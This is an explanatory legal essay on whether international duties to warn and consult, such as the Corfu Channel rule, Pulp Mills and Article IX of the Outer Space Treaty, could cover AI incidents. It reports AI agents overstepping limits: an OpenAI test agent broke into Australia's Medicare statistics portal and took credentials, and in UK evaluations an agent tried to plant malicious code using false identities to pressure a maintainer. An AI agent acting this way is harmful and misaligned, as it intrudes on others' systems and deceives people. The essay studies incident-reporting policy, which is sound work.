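# International duties to notify, consult and share information, and whether they can work for AI

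## What a duty to notify or consult consists of

States have long promised to warn one another of certain dangers. A government may have to tell other countries about an accident at a nuclear plant, an outbreak of disease, a missile launch or a large military exercise. Some agreements also require it to discuss a risky project with the countries that the project could harm. Most of these duties to notify and consult are older than modern artificial intelligence (AI), and how well they suit it depends on how states designed them.

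A duty to notify must specify who tells whom when an AI system built in one country causes trouble in another. In 2026 an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little human direction) run by the American company OpenAI breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government a month after the breach was discovered, by writing to a general public inbox. It also reports that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. The warning therefore came from the company, which chose when and where to send it.

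### Telling, talking, publishing and checking

Notification means that one state tells another state, or an international body, about an event or a planned activity. Under a 1986 convention, for example, a state must report a nuclear accident that could spread radiation beyond its borders. Consultation means talks between states about an activity that could affect one of them. The talks may be required, or the affected state may be entitled to ask for them. For example, a country downstream of a planned chemical plant might ask to discuss the safeguards before the plant gets its licence.

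A transparency measure is a release of information about capabilities, policies or activities that is not prompted by an emergency. For example, governments report their arms imports and exports to the United Nations (UN) Register of Conventional Arms. Verification means checking whether a party has kept its commitments, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do when they examine nuclear material that a state has declared.

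The distinction between notification and verification matters most in practice, because a recipient who gets only a notification has to take the sender's word. Arms control negotiators have rarely accepted that. In 1988 the UN General Assembly adopted the principle that adequate and effective verification is essential to every arms limitation agreement. The United Nations' *Verification in All Its Aspects* (1995) widened the concept to cover any commitment the parties want checked. A promise to report AI incidents could fall within that definition, although the definition does not oblige anyone to accept inspectors.

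### Binding duties and voluntary measures

A treaty binds the states that join it, and a state that breaks one must answer for the breach under international law. Governments can instead make a political commitment, which creates no legal obligation, though a government that breaks one loses trust and reputation. Some texts are harder to classify. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote its *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) in the form of a treaty, with references to "States Parties". But the General Assembly only took note of them, as Pemmaraju, the Commission's special rapporteur on the topic, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023). They do not bind any state as a treaty would, though parts of them may restate duties that states already owe under customary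 law.

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps, usually voluntary, that lower the risk of states misreading each other. They came out of the Cold War. Global Partners Digital's *Unpacking the GGE's framework on responsible state behaviour* recounts that each side feared the other would mistake an ordinary exercise, or troop movements near a border, for the start of an attack. One of the earliest was the direct communications link that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, so that either could ask the other about activity it did not understand.

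The idea entered diplomatic language at the Helsinki conference of 1975, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute. Thirty-five states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe, signed *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. They agreed to announce in advance any military manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops and to invite observers, both on a voluntary basis. The smaller European countries had pressed for these measures. The conference later became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which says the notification rule arose from a fear that an army could use a large, routine exercise as cover for a surprise attack.

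Confidence-building measures (CBMs) became a general UN tool when member states endorsed guidelines for them in the UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of the recommendations and decisions* (1988). The UN Disarmament Commission had adopted the guidelines by consensus. Practitioners now sort CBMs into transparency measures, such as publishing military doctrine; cooperative measures, such as naming points of contact; and restraint measures, in which a state promises not to do something.

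Puscas acknowledges that states apply voluntary measures selectively, deceive, and change course when their domestic politics change. She also finds that the lack of legal force has at times encouraged governments to take part. Anyone who designs an AI arrangement between rivals faces the same trade-off, since the rivals may only be willing to sign an agreement that either can abandon.

### The parts of a notification rule

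A notification rule has to settle eight matters, whatever its legal status. The International Law Commission's articles are a convenient illustration because they address all eight in one short text.

| Part | What it settles | Answer in the 2001 Draft Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event or plan sets off the duty | An assessment that indicates a risk of significant harm to another state, or an emergency |
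| Reporter | Who must give notice | The state where the activity takes place, or which has jurisdiction or control over it |
| Recipient | Who must receive it | The state likely to be affected |
| Deadline | How fast | "Timely" for a planned activity, "without delay" for an emergency |
| Content | What the notice contains | The risk, the assessment and the technical information behind it; in an emergency, all relevant and available information |
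| Follow-up | What happens next | A wait of up to six months for a reply, consultations on request, and exchange of information while the activity lasts |
| Confidentiality | What the reporter may hold back | Data vital to national security, industrial secrets and intellectual property, subject to good-faith cooperation |
| Consequence of silence | What follows if no notice comes | The other state may demand one, with documented reasons; a refusal can lead to consultations |

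In the chemical plant example, the host government must require a licence and base its decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad. If the assessment indicates either a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm, the government must send the assessment to the country downstream and wait up to six months for a response before deciding. Either country may then call for consultations. If the talks fail, the host may still license the plant, provided it takes the downstream country's interests into account.

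The procedure is weaker when the host country gives no notice. A country can then ask for notice only if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that it is at risk and documents them. During any consultations that follow, it can ask the host to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. If the dispute lasts six months, either side can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission, whose recommendations the parties need only consider in good faith. This procedure favours countries that can see a smokestack or test a river, because a country with no sign of the danger has nothing to document.

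Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter test to national AI rules in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They argue that no one can enforce a reporting duty in practice unless it specifies an addressee, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. Without a deadline, they say, no one can ever be in breach. Of the 27 provisions they found that require or recommend some reporting of serious AI incidents, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, six set a specific deadline, and only three have both a deadline and a consequence.

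The emergency rule in the Commission's articles would fail that standard too, because "without delay" is not a number of hours and the rule carries no penalty. The standard is probably too strict for relations between states, since a tribunal can still judge afterwards whether a government acted too slowly. But "without delay" gives little help to the official who has to decide on the day. Penalties are also sometimes left out on purpose. Schwab and colleagues note that India separated its planned national AI incident database from any threat of punishment so that people would use it.

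The trigger needs the most preparation. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of criteria for raising an alarm against ten real and constructed AI incidents. It concluded that triggers depend on definitions, and that definitions depend on data that somebody holds. A threshold that relies on facts nobody collects will never trigger the duty, however well it is drafted.

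### Why states accept these duties and why they withhold

States agreed to the hotline and the Helsinki rule because they feared surprise. A government that announces its exercise lowers the chance that a nervous neighbour will mobilise against it, so the sender gains as well as the recipient. The nuclear and health rules address a shared danger, since radiation and infection cross borders whatever governments intend. Reciprocity sustains these duties, because a state that must give warning this year may need one next year.

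States have equally ordinary reasons to keep quiet. A notice can reveal military or commercial secrets, so the Commission's articles let a state withhold some of them. Global Partners Digital points out that states can easily hide the development and testing of cyber capabilities, and a government that expects no one to find out has less reason to give notice.

Fear of blame also deters reporting. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules address this by applying a no-blame principle to investigations of near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. For AI, GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes trials of safe harbour arrangements, which would shield developers from some of the legal consequences if they report early and candidly. Governments also have an economic reason not to report,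 since a country that announces an outbreak may lose trade and visitors.

Rivalry strengthens all of these motives in AI. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek reprint of his *Foreign Affairs* article, argues that the United States and China each seem to believe they must outpace the other, and that mutual distrust has kept their cooperation on safety weak. The Cold War hotline shows that rivals can still agree to talk, but Washington and Moscow needed to tell each other about forces under their own command.

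### What is unusual about AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A training run is the computation that produces a model, in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training material. Engineers usually measure a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. SB 53, a Californian law of 2025, counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

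Schwab and colleagues used that line to sort countries. By outside estimates of computing power, no developer based in any of their twenty jurisdictions, which include the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan, had trained a model above it by 30 July 2026. Most of the strongest models come from the United States and China, so a duty on the state of origin would fall largely on those two governments. This strains reciprocity, because nearly all other states would benefit from the duty but have little of the same kind to offer in return.

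Moreover, private developers hold the relevant information. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. In September 2026, American officials announced a planned channel for AI incidents between the United States and China. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading AI companies in both countries do not currently give their governments the information this channel would carry. States can share only what they have received, so an international rule for AI needs a domestic rule that obliges companies to report to their own government. Cyber diplomacy faced this problem earlier, because private firms do much of the threat detection while CBMs apply to states.

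AI is also general-purpose, so its risks are harder to list than the substances in a chemical plant and the rivers they could reach. A single model may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, and every product built on it inherits its abilities, so assessing one application does not show the whole risk. Under the Commission's articles, the assessment that triggers notification would have to name a state likely to be affected, and for a widely used model that could be almost any state.

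A model's weights are a file, so copies spread quickly. Anyone who steals or downloads the file can run the model on suitable computers elsewhere, and the developer cannot recall it. Gomez and colleagues therefore count the theft of weights among the few events that should raise an alarm before anyone has confirmed harm. The developer knows about the theft but does not see the later damage, and the victims may not know its source.

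An event may also have no visible location. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, agents took unauthorised actions against real online projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure does not show how often products on sale would fail. In such a case the developer, the evaluator, the cloud provider and the maintainer may each hold part of the record and be in four different countries, and "the state where the activity takes place" could mean more than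 one of them.

Some harms also have no specific date. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call such harms standing conditions, meaning that they continue across a large population with no clear beginning and no single incident to isolate. A deadline that counts from an accident would never start for these harms, so Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in their rate or severity, as banks do with fraud losses.

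## The general duty to warn another state, tested on an AI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

No treaty specifically obliges states to warn one another when an AI system gets out of control. They may still owe a warning under customary international law, the rules that bind every state because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, recognised a duty to warn in its first case, which concerned sea mines.

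### A minefield in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. More than forty sailors died. Three weeks later the British navy swept the strait and found 22 moored mines. Britain accused Albania of laying them or of conniving with Yugoslavia to lay them, and Albania denied all knowledge. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but in April 1949 it held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because the Albanian government must have known of the minefield and had warned nobody.

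The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines applied only in wartime, so the Court relied on general principles to find a duty to announce the minefield to shipping in general and to warn the ships approaching it. These principles were elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

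The warning Albania had to give depended on how much time it had. If the mines had been laid only the night before, a general notice to shipping might have been impossible. But an Albanian lookout had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time to warn them directly.

The hardest point to prove was that Albania knew about the mines. The Court refused to presume that a government knows of every unlawful act in its territory, and left the burden of proof on Britain. But because a victim can rarely collect evidence inside another state's borders, the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inference left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the strait closely, and one of its coastal batteries had fired at British cruisers there earlier that year. Naval experts the Court sent to the coast concluded that lookouts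 would have noticed anyone laying the mines.

The Court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the mines, although Britain said it needed them as evidence. A state that suspects a danger in a neighbouring state therefore has no right to go in and look, and has to rely on inference and on what its neighbour tells it.

### Notice before an activity starts

The Corfu Channel judgment dealt with a danger that was already in the water. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles also cover planned activities, but they apply only to lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another state "through their physical consequences". Harm covers harm to people, property or the environment. In its commentary, the Commission explained that "significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. It must have a real detrimental effect, for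 example on health, industry or property, measurable by objective standards.

The commentary also requires the consequences to result from a physical quality of the activity itself. The Commission used this condition to exclude harm that one country's monetary or economic policy may do to another, however great that harm is.

Within that scope a state must exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. It does not have to guarantee that no harm occurs, so an explosion at a chemical plant does not by itself put a government in breach if the government licensed and supervised the plant properly. Reasonable care includes contingency plans for emergencies, and the government must send notice of an emergency by the fastest means it has.

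In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Uruguay had granted initial environmental authorisations for two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required it to inform a joint river commission first, so that the commission could make a preliminary assessment and Argentina could respond. The ICJ held that Uruguay had to give notice before deciding whether the plans were environmentally viable, because otherwise the two governments could not work on the assessment together.

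Uruguay had therefore broken its procedural duties. Argentina failed to prove that the one mill in operation had polluted the river in breach of the treaty, so the Court let the mill keep running and treated its declaration of the procedural breach as a sufficient remedy. A state can break the law by failing to notify another state even if no harm follows, but the consequences for it may be minor.

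The duty in *Pulp Mills* came from a treaty. In 2015, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court found that general international law requires much the same sequence as the Commission's articles: an assessment, then notice and, where necessary, consultation. Nicaragua's dredging programme did not carry a risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua did not have to notify Costa Rica.

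The Court's advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 is the fullest recent statement of these duties. The Court listed notification and consultation among the elements of due diligence, along with impact assessment, attention to scientific information and precaution under uncertainty. It called the standard of care for the climate stringent because the science shows that the threat is grave. It also held that states have a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment, whether or not they have joined a particular climate treaty.

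Two parts of the opinion are useful for AI. The Court applied the duty of prevention to damage that builds up from many sources around the world, whereas the older cases had concerned neighbouring states and a single strait or river. It also said that a state may be responsible if it fails to adopt the laws and measures needed to limit emissions by private actors. Advisory opinions do not bind states, however. This one also concerns environmental harm, so a lawyer would have to argue by analogy to apply it to a breached computer.

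### The Medicare portal, June to December 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The company gave its models research questions that they were supposed to answer from published statistics. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions.

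The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. It puts the intrusion at about 4 to 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June. Reports that give 18 June are consistent with this, since it was still 18 June in the United States.

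The agent made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI later identified activity at three other Australian bodies. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model obtained configuration data and logs. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the downloaded material appears to have been public. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had read anyone's medical records.

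OpenAI did not notice the Medicare intrusion for almost two months. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American AI company, and OpenAI then began to search its earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims. Its security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* dates the discovery to 11 August, and time zones may again explain the difference.

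The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, at least 29 days after the discovery, using an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox, began to test the claim after the weekend, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. TechRadar reports that Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

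Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public in New York on 23 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and had ordered the investigation to examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), conceded that it should have notified Australia sooner.

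OpenAI also corrected its account in the apology. It had written in its September email that it found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys, but it now said that the model had retrieved credentials from Services Australia. An agency that relied on the email alone would have had less reason to replace its passwords and keys.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". By then, OpenAI was reviewing its tests back to November 2025. After a further intrusion, into a New South Wales government system, it alerted the state within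 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as worded in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents. The government has not published the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). No independent account of the intrusion is therefore public, and much of what is known about the agent's actions comes from OpenAI.

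### Did the United States owe Australia a warning?

The direct effects of the Medicare breach probably fall below the threshold of significant harm. Albanese called them minor. The agent took aggregate statistics, internal files and credentials, and nobody has reported damage to health or property. But a warning is meant to prevent future harm, and the server's weakness remained open while OpenAI did not disclose its discovery. A hostile group could have found the same weakness in the four weeks between 12 August and 10 September. The case for a duty to warn therefore rests on what others might have done with the weakness. Its strength depends on what else they could have reached, which the Australian government has not disclosed.

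The requirement of physical consequences is harder to meet. The harm from copying a file does not come from the data centre's building, heat or electricity, so the Commission's articles fit the Medicare breach badly. They would fit better if an agent had switched off pumps at a waterworks, although a government could still argue that running an AI model lacks the physical quality that the Commission required of the activity itself.

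The Corfu Channel rule has no such requirement. It depends instead on whether someone in a state's territory did something contrary to another state's rights, which raises a different difficulty. Australia could argue that anyone who runs commands on its government servers without permission interferes with its sovereignty, but some governments, notably the United Kingdom, doubt that an intrusion breaks international law merely because it is unauthorised. Moreover, OpenAI is a company, and a company's breach of Australian criminal law does not automatically violate Australia's rights as a state. Lawyers who extend the rule to private intrusions ask whether the act would have been unlawful if the host government had done it.

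The United States could also answer that it did not know. Information Age's timeline from June to mid-September records what OpenAI and the Australian agencies knew and names no American official. OpenAI's knowledge does not count as the US government's, since the company is not an organ of the state. Under the Corfu Channel judgment, Australia would have to prove the government's knowledge, at least by inference. The court could infer Albania's knowledge because Albanian lookouts could see the strait, but American officials had no comparable view of a training run inside a private company.

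Australia might reply that Washington ought to have known. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it was public knowledge that OpenAI's agents could break into outside systems, and a careful government could have asked the company whom else they had reached. This argument has some force from late July onwards but almost none in June. Any duty that depends on knowledge also has a weakness, because a government that never asks its companies for reports can truthfully say that it had nothing to pass on. The climate opinion partly addresses this. If due diligence includes regulating private actors, the failure may be the lack of a rule that would have brought the information to the government.

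A state is responsible for a private company's acts when, for example, it instructs or controls them, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Washington directed OpenAI's test. But attribution matters less for the duty to warn, which concerns the state's own failure to act. Albania was responsible for not warning of the mines although nobody had proved who laid them. Similarly, a government that knew of a serious intrusion and kept quiet could be responsible even if it had no part in the intrusion.

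### Can a company's email stand in for a state's notice?

*Pulp Mills* gives the closest answer. The river commission had received information about the mills from the companies and other non-governmental sources, but the Court held that this could not replace the notice Uruguay owed. The treaty placed the duty on the state, and the notice was meant to start cooperation between the two governments. By this reasoning, OpenAI's email would not have discharged any duty the United States had.

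An emergency warning, however, is simply meant to prevent harm. If a fishing boat had warned the British destroyers in time, Albania's silence would have caused no deaths, and Britain would have had little to complain of. A company that discovers a breach can usually warn the victim faster than a foreign ministry, because it holds the technical record. A sensible reading would let a state meet its duty through the company, provided the state made the company responsible for prompt and accurate notice and checked that the notice arrived.

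OpenAI's message of 10 September would not have met that standard. It was wrong about the credentials and went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Under the Commission's articles a state must use the fastest means available, and the company had faster ones. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Altman in early September, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the news aggregator HeadTopics' version of an Australian report.

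### States and scholars on due diligence in cyberspace

Most of the legal argument about computers has concerned cyber operations, and scholars have gone further than many governments. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of international law by experts convened by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, includes a binding duty of due diligence. In the experts' view, a state must not let its territory be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them, even if those consequences are not physical. The experts accepted that a state may be in breach if it should have known of the operation, but they rejected a general duty to monitor networks for such operations.

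Coco and Dias argue in *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (2021) that lawyers need not look for a special cyber rule. They find several existing duties to protect other states and people, including the Corfu Channel duty and the duty to prevent cross-border harm, and see no reason why these should not cover information technology. On this view, governments that want an exception must make the case for it.

The Dutch government told parliament in 2019 that it regards due diligence as an obligation in its own right, and it does not require physical damage either. The United States disagrees, and told a UN expert group in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed to establish due diligence as a general obligation. The United Kingdom argued the same year that no specific customary rule yet existed, since UN member states had described due diligence as a voluntary norm for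 cyberspace. Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. The government that would have owed Australia a warning therefore had, by its own account, no legal duty to give one.

The disagreement is about whether a general rule needs fresh practice for each new technology. The ICJ did not think so in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, where it applied older rules of war to weapons that did not exist when states accepted those rules. But governments deliberately made the cyber norm voluntary, which is evidence of what they believed the law to be. They also had practical reasons, since a duty to prevent every harmful operation could require intrusive surveillance of private networks. *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* (Jensen and Watts, 2017) adds that victim states could use a breach of the duty to justify countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts that a state takes to make another comply),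 which might make conflict more likely.

These objections are much stronger against a duty to monitor than against a duty to pass on a warning. A government that already has evidence of a serious danger can share it without searching any network. The argument for a binding rule is therefore strongest where a government knows of the danger, and nothing in the Medicare case suggests that the US government did.

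Australia's own statements would not have helped it much. In its 2017 cyber strategy, it said that a state aware of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory should take reasonable steps to end it. An internationally wrongful act is one that breaches a state's obligations, so an intrusion by a private company's agent would not ordinarily qualify. Even if it did, there would have been nothing left to stop, because the agent's run ended long before OpenAI discovered it. Australia lacked information, which a duty only to stop harmful acts would not have supplied.

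*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, deals specifically with AI and reaches a stronger conclusion. It argues that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, based on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the possible harm is irreversible. Governments dispute whether the precautionary principle is a general rule of law, and human rights duties are owed mainly to people under a state's own jurisdiction. Even if the argument succeeds, it obliges a state to regulate its own developers but does not establish whom that state must warn, or how soon, when one of their systems enters a foreign computer.

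## Outer space: consultation over harmful interference

Many governments that doubt they owe each other warnings about cyber operations have accepted a written duty to consult about space. Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires a state to consult others before it does something in space that could disturb their activities. According to the Secure World Foundation (2025), a space policy organisation, the treaty had 116 parties at the start of 2024, including the United States, China and Russia. Yet by 2022 no state had formally invoked the consultation clause, although four had destroyed satellites with missiles since 2007. Separate rules require governments to coordinate radio frequencies before a satellite enters service, and operators rely on them constantly.

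### The copper needles of Project West Ford

The clause goes back to Project West Ford, an early 1960s experiment in which the US Air Force meant to release hundreds of millions of fine copper needles into orbit to form a belt that reflected radio signals. Astronomers feared that the belt would spoil their observations. *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities* (Listner 2022) recounts that a special committee found these fears unsubstantiated, but the Kennedy administration still promised to suspend further launches until scientists had studied the results of the first.

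That launch, in October 1961, failed because some of the needles stayed in clumps. The Soviet Union protested at the UN. In May 1962 the Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, set up a group on harmful space experiments. The group demanded that the United States consult it before trying again, and the United States agreed to do so and to give advance warning. The second launch, in May 1963, worked, and eight weeks later scientists found that it had not harmed astronomy.

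In December 1963 the UN General Assembly included a duty to consult in its declaration of principles for space, and the 1967 treaty repeated it in almost the same words. The drafters had in mind a project with public plans that critics could assess, but most later disputes have concerned activities that governments kept secret.

### Article IX clause by clause

Article IX begins by requiring states to act in space "with due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties (United Nations, 2002). Mineiro (2010) takes this to mean that a state must consider other states' rights to use space peacefully, both when it plans an activity and while it carries it out. Listner suggests asking what a reasonably prudent state would do in the same position, but concedes that rival powers will answer differently.

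States must also avoid contaminating space and celestial bodies, and avoid damaging the Earth's environment with matter brought back from space. Listner finds that this is the only part of the article that states visibly apply, through national guidelines on planetary protection.

The duty to consult applies only to an activity or experiment that a state or its nationals plan to carry out in outer space. It excludes accidents, since nobody can consult in advance about something they did not intend. Mineiro leaves open whether an operation from the ground, such as jamming the signals sent up to a satellite, takes place "in outer space".

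The planning state must also have "reason to believe" that the activity "would cause potentially harmful interference", but the treaty defines neither phrase. Mineiro distinguishes interference with observation, with radio signals and with physical movement. He concludes that the planning state has wide latitude because it judges for itself whether it has such reason. Listner objects that "potentially" sets the threshold absurdly low, because no government can be certain that a launch will disturb nobody. Both readings have the same practical result, because consulting becomes a policy choice if almost every launch could meet the condition and each government decides whether its own does.

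The duty to consult applies only to risks to the peaceful activities of other parties to the treaty. A state would not have to consult about a danger to a satellite that carried nuclear weapons in breach of the treaty.

If these conditions are met, the state must undertake "appropriate international consultations before proceeding". The treaty does not describe a procedure. Mineiro infers that the state must at least contact the countries at risk and tell them enough to protect their satellites. During the negotiations Japan proposed that states report to the UN Secretary-General, but the Soviet Union objected that direct contact would be faster. The objection was reasonable, but as a result no office collects the notices or detects when a state fails to send one.

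SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study of the law on solar power satellites, points out that consultation gives the other side no veto. It also argues that a state that refused to consult would expose itself to the dispute procedures of the UN Charter.

Other states may also request consultation if they have reason to believe that someone else's plan would interfere with peaceful activities, but they must first know about the plan. Mineiro doubts that this right adds much in law, since any government can already write to another, and expects states to use it mainly to embarrass a government that refuses to reply. Listner points out that a request could reveal how the requesting state learned of the plan.

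Article IX therefore supplies only some of what a notification rule needs. It identifies the state that must act and requires consultation before the activity, which sets a rough deadline. Its trigger is vague, and it does not specify the content of the talks, how long they should last or what happens if nobody consults.

Article VI of the treaty, however, solves a problem that weakened Australia's position in the Medicare case. It makes each state internationally responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires the state to authorise and continually supervise them. If an American satellite operator breaks the treaty's rules, the US government cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the operator is a private company. Because the company needs a licence, the government can also learn its plans before launch.

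### Duties to inform and the register of space objects

Three other provisions require states to share information but not to consult. Under Article V, a state must "immediately inform" the other parties or the Secretary-General of any phenomena it discovers in space that could endanger astronauts. This is the treaty's only duty to give an emergency warning, and it applies whether or not the state caused the danger.

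Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty is broader than the duty to consult in Article IX, but weaker. States agree to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". A government can announce a launch without disclosing the satellite's purpose and still comply.

The 1975 Registration Convention is more specific. The launching state must enter each object it puts into orbit in a national register and send the Secretary-General the object's designation, date and place of launch, basic orbital parameters and general function. It must also report when the object is no longer in orbit. The Secretary-General keeps a central register that anyone may consult.

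The duty starts after the launch, and the deadline is only "as soon as practicable". The requirement to state an object's "general function" also leaves room for evasion. Russia has registered military satellites as serving the purposes of its defence ministry, from which a neighbouring operator can learn very little. The convention helps more with identifying objects than with preventing harm. If a state cannot identify an object that has damaged its property, countries with tracking facilities must help as far as feasible.

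Outsiders can check the register because radars and telescopes track most objects in orbit. In *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) describes an online index, created in 2001, that also lets states see which objects remain unregistered.

### China in 2007, the United States in 2008 and Starlink in 2021

On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile, leaving more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. China confirmed the test on 23 January. According to Listner, China claimed to have alerted the United States, Japan and others, but even if it did so before the test, it did not invoke Article IX. Japan asked China for confirmation only after the test, too late to use Article IX's clause on planned activities. Western intelligence agencies probably knew that China was preparing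 a test, but no government requested consultation.

Other governments protested, but none brought a legal claim. Later in 2007 the UN's space committee adopted voluntary guidelines that advise against destroying satellites in ways that leave long-lived debris.

On 14 February 2008 the United States announced that its navy would shoot down USA-193, a failed spy satellite falling towards Earth with a tank of toxic fuel. James Jeffrey, the deputy national security adviser, said that the operation did not meet the standard for consultation under Article IX, but that Washington would keep other countries informed. A missile hit the satellite about a week later, at an altitude low enough that most of the debris soon fell back to Earth. Listner finds that no state requested consultation between the announcement and the strike. China asked for data afterwards.

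The United States therefore gave notice but denied that it had to consult. The advance notice let other operators prepare, which they could not do when China gave none. However, the United States alone decided whether its plan threatened interference, as Mineiro's reading of the treaty allows.

India in 2019 and Russia in November 2021 also destroyed satellites without invoking Article IX. After the Russian test, the crew of the International Space Station, including its Russian members, sheltered in their docked spacecraft. The Belgian research institute GRIP (2026) notes that states condemn such tests but that space law neither prohibits nor regulates them. Since 2022, several governments have instead promised not to carry out destructive tests with missiles, and the General Assembly has called on other states to do the same.

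Listner argues that these silences may have created a customary exception for national security activities. He cites a retired Russian general who said in 2021 that Russia was not obliged to warn anyone of its anti-satellite tests. This evidence is weak, because the general did not clearly speak for the government, and Listner himself calls the exception "notional for the time being". The International Court of Justice's predecessor held in 1927 that not acting creates custom only if states believe they have a duty not to act. Governments that skip an awkward consultation do not normally believe the law forbids them to consult. Still, the record gives little reason to expect states to consult over military activities, whatever the treaty says.

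The third case involved a private company, the American firm SpaceX. On 1 July and 21 October 2021 China's space station moved to avoid SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The station had a crew aboard both times, according to South China Morning Post's *SpaceX Starlink satellites twice came too close, China tells UN chief*. On 3 December China complained to the Secretary-General. The UN's record, UNOOSA's *Note verbale dated 3 December 2021 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2021), lists the complaint as a notification under Article V.

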